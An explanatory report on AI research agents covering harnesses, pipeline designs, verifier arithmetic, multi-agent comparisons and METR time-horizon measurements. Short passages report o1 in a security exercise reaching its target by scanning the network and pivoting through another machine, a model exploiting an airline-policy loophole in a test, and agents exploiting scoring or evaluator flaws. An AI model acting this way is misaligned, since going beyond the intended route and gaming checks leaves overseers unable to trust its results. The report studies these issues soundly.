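# Reasoning models, tools and research pipelines: what AI agents have been shown to discover on their own

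## What are these systems, and what would count as autonomous innovation?

AI research agents are computer systems that work on a question or task over many steps, running searches, programs and sometimes laboratory instruments, and return a result. Each is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of writing that produces text one small piece at a time. People now use these systems in mathematics, software, biology and the study of AI itself. Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that they can "carry out research projects" and are starting to push the boundaries of science. How much of that work should be credited to the system rather than the people around it depends partly on how we define some terms that announcements tend to use loosely.

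### Reasoning models, tools and agents

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, and to correct them, before it answers. OpenAI released an early version of one, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training process strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned in this way to catch its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high school students, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. Scores rose with more training and with more time for the model to write out its steps. The benefit of extra time gave companies a reason to build systems that run for hours.

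A reasoning model can get new information through a tool call, which is a structured request to run something outside the model, such as a search or a program, and return the result. Writing out reasoning steps doesn't provide new information without such a call. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini, which make tool calls while they reason. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train them in both how and when to use tools. When asked how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's, o3 can search for utility data, write code for a forecast, draw a graph and explain the result. With access to the programming language Python, o4-mini solved 99.5% of the problems on the 2025 AIME. OpenAI warned against comparing that figure with the scores of models without tools.

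An agent is a model run in a loop. It chooses an action, takes it with a tool, reads the result and chooses the next action. The software that runs the loop is called the harness, and it supplies the tools, memory, instructions and stopping rules. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop and calls the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding", while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. A better harness can therefore raise a score with no change in the model.

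*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, the list of tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call or a final message. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a final message.

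The prompt cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can take in and produce in one call. When a Codex run passes a set threshold, the harness replaces the accumulated record with a shorter one. Many hours into a job, an agent may therefore be working from a condensed version of what it did earlier.

### One run, step by step

An invented example shows how the parts work together. A user in Denver has a pressure sensor that reads 836 hectopascals. The weather service reports 1,015 for the same place and hour, so the user asks an agent to explain the difference.

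1. The model writes a short plan and a tool call, a web search on how weather services report air pressure. The harness runs the search and returns a page explaining that the services convert readings to their sea-level equivalent. The page includes the formula.
2. The model requests the file of station details, which gives the altitude in metres as "1,609". It then writes a short Python program to work backwards from 1,015 to the pressure expected at that height.
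3. The harness runs the program, which stops with an error. Python cannot turn "1,609" into a number because of the comma.
4. The harness adds the error message to the prompt. The model writes a corrected program that removes the comma, and this one returns 835.8.
5. The model writes a final message with no tool call. The sensor is sound, it reports, and the two figures describe the same air, one at Denver's altitude and one adjusted to sea level. The loop ends.

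The comma was easy to fix because it produced an error message. If the file had instead given the altitude in feet, as 5,280, and the program had treated the number as metres, it would have run without an error message and returned 521. Only a comparison with the sensor's 836 would have exposed the mistake. In this run the sensor reading is the verifier, meaning whatever decides whether an output is right. In other work the verifier may be a test, an experiment, another model, a person, or a program that checks every line of a mathematical proof.

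The loop itself does not require a verifier. The run ended because the model stopped calling tools, and it would have ended the same way with a wrong answer. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent. Its run may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

A pipeline joins several such steps, from question to result, so that each step's output becomes the next one's input. *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that link reading the literature, forming hypotheses, planning and running experiments, and analysing data, and that use new evidence to inform the next decision. These systems differ considerably in how they join the parts and where people step in.

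Long assignments are no longer unusual. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. A language model estimated those hours from the transcripts, and OpenAI calls the figures directional rather than exact. The figures also count requests, not all of which the agents may have completed correctly.

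### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI had put these developments in order on a five-level scale before most of them happened. It presented the scale to its staff on July 9, 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later, according to PYMNTS. The scale was meant to track progress towards artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

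| Level | Name | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation in ordinary language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve problems about as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Take actions, for as long as several days, for a user |
| 4 | Innovators | Help with invention |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of a whole organization |

OpenAI told its staff that it was at level 1 of its new scale for tracking AI progress and close to level 2. The scale sorts systems by the kind of thing they do. Google DeepMind had published a different scale the year before. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that DeepMind's scale runs from "emerging" to "superhuman", and so grades how well a system performs.

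Unlike a ladder of grades, a ladder of activities assumes that each rung helps a system reach the next. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described such a progression a few days after the release of o1. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) quotes him as saying that the best thing about level two, reasoning, is that "it enables level three relatively quickly". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is upgrading itself* reports that, at the same event, he said level three, agents, would then lead to systems that can innovate.

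Much of research consists of working out what to try, trying it and reading the result, and agents already run this loop. Where a reliable check is easy to run, a system can keep proposing and testing ideas until one passes, and it is hard to name anything else it would need to innovate on its own.

Parts of research that have no such check are harder. The Decoder, drawing on Pachocki's interview with *Nature*, reports that classic reinforcement learning works best on tasks with clear right and wrong answers, while training on human feedback handles messier problems but does not scale as well. Deciding which question deserves a year of work is a very messy problem, so models may not get better at it as they get better at proofs and programs. The same article mentions a paper suggesting that reasoning training adds no new capabilities and only helps a model apply what it already knows. Even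 if the paper is right, that objection seems weaker, because people also make discoveries by combining known methods. Pachocki saw "significant evidence" that the models could discover novel insights.

Sources also differ on the wording of level four. The document that Bloomberg reproduced, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), describes AI that can "aid in invention", while The Decoder's summary describes systems that "can make new inventions". A program that finds a useful old paper for an inventor arguably meets the first description but clearly not the second. Axios also noted that neither OpenAI's scale nor Google's mentions systems that act on their own initiative, without human direction. Reaching level four would therefore be only weak evidence of autonomy.

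### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of AI discovery often conflate three claims. The first is that a system can finish a set task, such as proving a given statement, speeding up a program or explaining a measurement. The second is that it can carry out a whole project, which means turning a broad question into tasks, doing them, noticing when one has gone wrong and judging when the answer is good enough. The third and most ambitious is that it can choose a worthwhile project, which means picking a question that nobody assigned and being right that the answer matters.

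OpenAI's own statements mostly distinguish carrying out research from choosing what to research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its larger goal for 2028, as Pachocki describes it in a quotation in eWeek's *OpenAI's Plan*, is "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". That description is about carrying out projects, and OpenAI's *The work now within reach* states that people still set the research priorities and judge the results. Guo and colleagues forecast that this division will last, with AI doing the large-scale exploration and people remaining central to framing problems.

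The difficulty of a problem is a poor guide to whether solving it shows independent judgment. OpenAI reports in *The work now within reach* that one of its internal models produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that is harder than the mathematics in most research projects. But mathematicians had chosen the problem, stated it precisely and attached a prize to it more than twenty years earlier. A modest finding on a question that an agent picked for itself would be better evidence of independent judgment, even though the mathematics would be weaker.

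A testable definition of autonomous innovation is producing a new, correct and useful result without human decisions between the assignment and the result. People still set the assignment, so a system can meet this definition without choosing a project, and the third claim has to be argued separately.

### Five questions to ask of a result

Whether a particular result meets that definition, and which of the three claims it supports, turns on five questions:

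1. Who chose the problem?
2. Who intervened on the way?
3. What checked the result?
4. Was it new?
5. How many attempts lay behind each success?

By this standard, the Denver run was autonomous but not innovative. A person set the problem, nobody intervened, and the sensor reading confirmed the answer, but the explanation is in any introduction to meteorology.

Choosing a problem involves more than wording the assignment. Someone who picks problems that suit a machine from a long list has done some of the research, because knowing which questions are ready to be solved is part of a researcher's skill. Someone who turns a vague puzzle into a precise statement that a program can check has also done some of it.

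Human interventions are easy to overlook because they can be small. In Bolin's example, Codex adds a diagram to a document, the user replies that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and the harness treats the reply as the start of a new turn. In a research run, an equally short remark, such as "try the other case first", might supply the decisive idea. Harnesses also include points where people can step in. Codex, for example, has instructions on when to ask permission before running a command. If a report says only that an agent worked for three days, readers can't tell how many such remarks and approvals it received.

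Anthropic divides checks on an agent's work into those done by code, by models and by people. Code is fast and objective but may reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. A model is more flexible, but its verdicts vary from run to run and need calibration against human experts. Human experts are the gold standard, but they are slow and expensive. Even a check that works as designed can give the wrong verdict. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, which in Anthropic's view gave the customer a better solution than the one the test expected. A pass can also mislead. In a security exercise that Axios describes, the software that o1 was supposed to attack was not running, so o1 got the target information by scanning the network and going through another machine. Anyone who looked only at the final answer would have thought that o1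 had successfully attacked the intended software.

Novelty has to be checked separately from correctness, because a correct answer may already be known. OpenAI's Kevin Weil and several colleagues announced that GPT-5 had solved open mathematical problems. According to The Decoder, mathematicians soon pointed out that the model had found existing solutions in old research papers, and the OpenAI staff deleted their posts. A proof checker would have accepted those solutions. Weil later argued, fairly, that recovering forgotten answers saves researchers time, but that is a very good literature search rather than a new discovery.

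The number of attempts matters because even an unreliable agent can succeed if it tries enough times. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the probability that every attempt succeeds is *p*^*k*. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts, but one that succeeds 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. A fair reading of reported successes would therefore require the hit rate, which is the share of all attempts, published or not, that succeeded.

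OpenAI's results from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, show how much a model's score can depend on the number of submissions allowed. Under contest rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem, a model built on o1 scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The contest had an automatic grader to reject the thousands of wrong programs, but in a field without one, people would have to check the attempts themselves.

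## How are models, tools and agents joined into a pipeline?

The pipeline behind OpenAI's informatics results was very simple. A model wrote programs, and a grader rejected the wrong ones. Research pipelines need more parts because the question often starts out vague and the work is too long for one context window. Most have a planner, workers with tools, a shared memory, a verifier and a selection step. A single model often fills several roles under different instructions.

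### The working parts

The planner takes a research question and any data and constraints, and returns a list of tasks. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Deep Research, whose planner gives each task a goal, a type (literature search or data analysis) and, for an analysis, a dataset. This planner runs again after every round, with the findings so far as part of its input. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCION, whose plan lists the stages, the tools and expected output for each, the points at which to check the work, and a fallback in case a stage fails.

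A worker is an agent that takes a brief and returns a result. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a main agent that tracks the whole investigation and sends briefs to several workers at once. In SCION, the workers' searches, errors and dead ends stay in their own records, and only a summary goes back to the coordinator. Zheng and colleagues chose this arrangement because failed attempts and tool output would otherwise bury the main decisions in a long project. However, the coordinator cannot notice a problem that the summary leaves out.

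The shared memory collects the workers' results and supplies the information that later steps need. In Deep Research, it is a summary of the objective, current hypothesis, discoveries, methods and datasets, and a model rewrites it after each round. A false finding that gets into the summary becomes a premise of every later plan.

A verifier takes a candidate result and returns a verdict or a score. Verifiers vary widely in strength. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, put proof checkers at the top, followed by tests that a computer can run and by physical experiments, with a model's own opinion near the bottom. They cite the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, who found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones. Some pipelines can finish without any outside check. For example, Deep Research in its fully autonomous mode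 stops when the planner proposes no more tasks, or after 20 rounds by default.

The selection step chooses one or a few candidates from several, either as the final answer or as starting points for another round. It usually relies on the verifier's scores, but it can work without them. A majority vote, for example, picks the most common answer, whether or not it is right.

### Four general designs

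The simplest design is a fixed sequence of stages. The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI, goes from an idea to code, then experiments, then a paper. A fixed order makes a run easy to follow, but a weak idea passes through every later stage unless something sends it back. Deep Research repeats its sequence of planning, work and reflection, so later rounds can correct earlier ones. In its semi-autonomous mode, a separate agent pauses the run to ask the user for advice when findings contradict each other or the next steps lead in incompatible directions.

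In a search over candidate programs, the model receives some of the best programs so far and writes variations on them. An evaluator runs and scores each variation, the high-scoring ones join the pool, and the cycle repeats. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work this way. Most of the candidates can be useless, because a bad program wastes little more than the time it takes to write and run. But someone has to supply the evaluator, which means turning the goal into a number before the search begins.

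Many research questions have no evaluator that a computer can run. For these, a pipeline can generate many candidates and rank them, usually with a model as the judge. Google's Co-Scientist, for example, runs a tournament in which a model compares hypotheses with one another. Ranking always yields a winner, even when every candidate is wrong, and the judge may respond to irrelevant features. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined MAS-Zero, a framework in which a model picks the final answer from a list of nine candidates. GPT-4o picked the first more than 45% of the time, and the later rounds of search supplied fewer than 15% of the final answers. Some of the early candidates probably deserved to win, but in that case the later rounds added computing costs and changed little.

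In the last design, many agents work in parallel on the same problem or on different parts of it, and they may or may not communicate. The best-known case is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, which used about 10,000 agents. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent has its own robot, tests its own hypothesis about how to train it, and copies or merges training recipes that worked for other agents. Adding agent-robot pairs greatly reduced the time it took to find a reliable recipe.

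Running agents in parallel saves time but does not reduce the amount of work. *From Delegation to Coordination* measures the speedup by dividing the total number of steps in the job by the number on its longest chain of dependent steps. Suppose a main agent takes 5 steps and four workers take 10 each, all at once. The job has 45 steps, but the longest chain has 15, so it finishes three times as fast as it would in sequence, though all 45 steps still have to be paid for.

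Pipelines often combine these designs. A fixed sequence may contain a search at one stage, and several searches may run in parallel.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose a pipeline has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time. If the result is right only when every step is right, the pipeline succeeds with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%.

A check after each step helps a lot. Let *e* be the probability that a step fails, *q* the share of failures that the check catches, and *r* the probability that a retry also fails. According to Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, the probability that the step is still wrong after one retry is

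*e*(1 − *q*) + *eqr*

The first term covers the failures the check misses, and the second covers those it catches but the retry does not fix. With a 5% failure rate, a check that catches 80% of failures and a retry as reliable as the first attempt, the sum is 1% + 0.2% = 1.2%. Each step now succeeds 98.8% of the time, and the chain of ten succeeds 89% of the time. The formula assumes the check never turns a correct output into a wrong one.

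Both results also assume that failures are independent, but failures often aren't. When the same model does the work and checks it, it may miss a mistake for the same reason it made it. If the check misses half of the failures this way and catches 80% of the rest, it catches only 40% of all failures instead of 80%, and the chain's success rate drops from 89% to 73%. The model may also repeat the original mistake when it retries.

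Errors can also spread from one step to the next. Anchan and Sen had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, keep a running balance through a long list of transactions. Some transactions were fees set as a percentage of the balance, so applying the percentage correctly to a wrong balance still gave a wrong fee. Late in the list, the model got 3 of 55 fees wrong when the preceding balance was right, and 283 of 340 when the preceding balance was wrong.

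The failure rate may also change over a run. When a single agent handled the whole list, it got 2.7% of transactions wrong while its context held fewer than 2,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), and 71% once the context held more than 36,000. A step that is 95% reliable at the start of a run may be much less reliable by the end, so the estimate of 60% may be too high. But if failures cluster on a few hard cases, more of the remaining cases get through without any error than simple multiplication predicts.

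### The arithmetic of many attempts

An agent with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts (1 − 0.98^200, by the formula given earlier). On average, four of the 200 answers will be right, and the pipeline has to find them among 196 wrong ones.

Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. On average it accepts four right answers and about two wrong ones, so about a third of what it accepts is wrong. If *p* is the chance of success per attempt and *f* is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, the wrong share of what it accepts is

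(1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A faultless verifier (*f* = 0) removes this error, which is a large part of the appeal of formal proof. With any other verifier, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises as the task gets harder. If the chance that an attempt is correct falls from 2% to 0.1%, about 91% of the answers the same verifier accepts are wrong. A verifier that works well on ordinary problems can therefore be almost useless on the hard ones that people most want to solve.

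A search over programs makes false acceptances even more likely because it builds on whatever scored well, including any program that exploits a flaw in the evaluator. The exploit can then spread to other programs in the pool.

The 98% figure assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. If a model instead has a 4% chance per attempt on half of a set of problems and no chance on the other half, the average is still 2%, but 200 attempts on each problem solve only about 50% of the set. Attempts by one model often fail on the same problems because every copy has the same gaps in knowledge. The same limit applies to voting. In Anchan and Sen's model, extra votes stop helping once most copies share the remaining errors.

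### One agent or several

Several agents usually use more compute than one, so a fair comparison has to hold compute constant. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, attempted this at Google and MIT with 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design. They gave every design the same tools and instructions. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

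- independent agents, whose outputs the harness joined together without comparing them;
- agents under a coordinator;
- agents that debated as peers;
- a hybrid with both a coordinator and peer messages.

The table gives each benchmark's average single-agent score and the relative gain or loss from using a team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% (coordinator) | +57% (independent) |
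| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% (debate) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% (debate) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (coordinator) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

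On average, using a team instead of a single agent made almost no difference (−0.3%). Large effects depended on how well the work could be divided. In the finance tasks, separate agents could research the news, the official filings and the effects on operations, and a coordinator could then combine their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, and only the third agent did necessary work.

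Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This finding is best treated as a rule of thumb, because the statistical term behind it becomes uncertain once the analysis accounts for the small number of benchmarks (six), and the newest models in the study are now more than a year old.

It is also unclear whether the teams and the single agent used equal compute. Kim and colleagues say in one place that they matched total iterations and in another that they matched total tokens, yet they report that teams took 58% to 515% more turns than the single agent. If the teams used more compute, the evidence that they did worse on some tasks is stronger, but the extra compute may explain part of their gain in finance.

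A later test, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), controlled the budget more directly by setting the same limit on reasoning tokens for a single agent and for five kinds of team. The questions required linking several facts. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best kind of team 38.8%. With 10,000, the figures were 42.6% and 42.3%. Teams were clearly ahead only at 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

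Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages that team members write from *C*. If *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Messages made from the context cannot contain more information about the answer than the context itself. A single agent that used its context perfectly would therefore do at least as well as any team relying on such messages.

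The theorem still allows a team to outperform a single agent in two cases. The first is when the context is long or messy, because real models use such contexts badly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a team that worked in sequence did better than the single agent. The second is when workers have tools, which can bring in information missing from the original context. The experiment had no tools, so it is a poor guide to pipelines whose workers search the literature or run experiments.

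Anchan and Sen's experiment with transaction lists shows how much a fresh context can help. It compared the single agent with a relay in which each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a short note for the next. On lists of 20 transactions, the single agent got the final balance right 49% of the time and the relay 64%. The figures were 4% and 18% for 50 transactions, and 0% and 10% for 100. Both systems had the same token limit per transaction, not counting the relay's notes, but for the longest lists they generated about the same amount of text overall. Much of the benefit came from clearing the context, which a single agent can also do. Codex, for example, replaces its accumulated record with a shorter one, which lightens the context but loses detail, as the relay's notes do.

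Jwalapuram and colleagues compared a majority vote over five answers from a single model with six frameworks that automatically design teams of agents. The vote usually did as well or better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Half of the final designs from one framework, AFlow, did little more than run the same prompt three times and combine the answers.

The researchers then built a finance task that divides neatly into parts, and their own pipeline for it, in which ordinary code assigns the work and picks the final answer. GPT-5 scored 57.0% with voting and 96.5% in this pipeline, at a similar cost, while the best automatic framework added only 6 points. Dividing the work well helped far more than adding agents, and here people had designed the division. Credit for a pipeline's result should take into account who divided the work.

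The strongest recent evidence for teams comes from tasks with an automatic scorer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave 100 agents 12 hours each on 12 tasks, including faster programs for graphics chips, formal proofs and browser security. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and worked either alone or in ten teams of ten. Each team shared a forum for notes. In both cases the scorer picked the best result. The teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On the formal-proof task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0.

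Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected best of *N* independent results is roughly

*μ* + *σ*√(2 ln *N*)

The second term grows very slowly. By more exact calculation, the best of 100 results is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10 about 1.5. Grouping 100 agents into ten teams should therefore improve the best result if it raises the mean by more than about one standard deviation and the spread stays the same. On a task of classifying the points in a network, it raised the mean by 2.3 standard deviations. The model correctly predicted whether teams would win on 9 of the 12 tasks. Its predictions were worst where scores were far from a bell curve.

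The ten small teams beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried both. A large team produces only one result for the scorer to judge, and its members may settle on the same approach. Teams also did worse when a manager assigned the work, although a coordinator worked best in Kim and colleagues' finance tasks. The search for a faster program may lack the obvious subtasks that a manager can assign in financial research.

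The benefit of sharing experience between agents may also depend on the model. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), four agents wrote programs for graphics chips, either separately or with access to one another's experience. Sharing produced faster programs on all four tasks with GPT-6 Astra, but on only one of three with the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna. The study did not measure efficiency at equal compute.

All of Wang and colleagues' tasks had a scorer that agents could call at any time. Without a scorer, a pipeline could run ten teams but would have no dependable way to choose among their results. With one, adding a second agent can be a better use of compute than running a single agent for longer. On the network task, doubling a single agent's session from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Using the extra hours for a second agent and having the two share notes raised the average by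 5.4 points.

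## How long a task can one agent finish on its own?

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually one half. The agent's own running time is a poor measure of its ability, because one agent may work for twelve hours without making progress while another needs twenty minutes for a job that would take a person a full day.

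METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and its graph of rising horizons became one of the best-known charts in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the graph often imply that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR's method supports a narrower conclusion.

### From human times to a horizon

METR first pays professionals to do a set of tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents.

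METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it successfully, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. When METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

Each agent then attempts every task six times, within limits on time and tokens. Models and keyword searches flag runs that may have exploited the scoring, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore them. METR plots success against the logarithm of the time each task takes a human, so the step from one hour to two is as wide as the step from eight to sixteen. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the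 curve gives a 50% success rate.

Let *h* be the agent's 50% horizon, *t* the human time for a task and *β* the steepness of the curve. The predicted chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β* log₂(*h*/*t*)))

When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *p* is one half. Each doubling of *t* multiplies the odds of failure by *e*^*β*. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average *β* on the original tasks is roughly 0.6, so a task twice as long has about 1.8 times the odds of failure.

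The same formula shows why the 80% horizon is so much shorter. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives

log₂(*h*/*t*) = ln 4 / *β* = 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3

The task has to be halved about 2.3 times, to about a fifth of its length. Measured horizons fit this fairly well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5.

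With a slope of 0.6, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of succeeding on tasks of about 5.4 hours, a 90% chance on tasks of about 2 hours, and an 18% chance on a task of 160 hours, roughly a working month. By the same formula, its 99% horizon would be eight minutes, but METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

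An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. METR found that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

A horizon also does not limit how much work a pipeline can do. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many agents could divide them. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

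### Horizons up to November 2026

The table gives 50% horizons on the 228-task set that METR adopted in January 2026. The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
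| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen towards the bottom because the set had few tasks that the newest models could not do. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she already thought that forecast was much too low. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

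METR then built harder tasks. Using them, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three eight-hour working days, on work with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. From 2019 to 2025, it had doubled about every seven months, or grown a little over threefold in a year.

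Kinniment and colleagues also compared the models directly with skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks, and the models usually matched or beat the people tested. This comparison is in some ways easier to interpret than a time horizon, because it doesn't require fitting a curve or guessing how long a task would take someone.

The results were weaker on tasks that a program cannot score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

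According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet it also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true only if a design can pass METR's bar without being useful in practice. Either way, the models have improved, but nobody can yet estimate a doubling time for that improvement. METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain difficult to establish.

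Designing an evaluation resembles running a research project more than fixing a program does. The designer has to decide what is worth measuring and notice when a test measures something else. A 27-hour horizon is therefore good evidence that an agent can finish a long task it has been given, but much weaker evidence that it can carry out a whole research project.

### How much error is in the figures?

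The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. METR rated 31 tasks in the January set at eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them. The other 26 lengths were estimates, and the horizons of the best models depend heavily on those tasks.

The estimates also depend on the tasks. When METR moved from its original 170 tasks to the new set and a new harness, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models were unchanged. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

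Errors in estimated task length make the fitted curve too flat. If some tasks rated at ten hours really take three, and others take thirty, success appears to fall more gradually with length than it does. For a model near the upper edge of the task set, this raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that a correction might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. This would shrink a fivefold gap between the two horizons to about threefold. The estimate is very uncertain, and the note does not rule out a reduction in the 50% horizon as small as zero or as large as 60%.

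The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertain human times and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

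An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so the time between doublings stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change that time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the graph shows.

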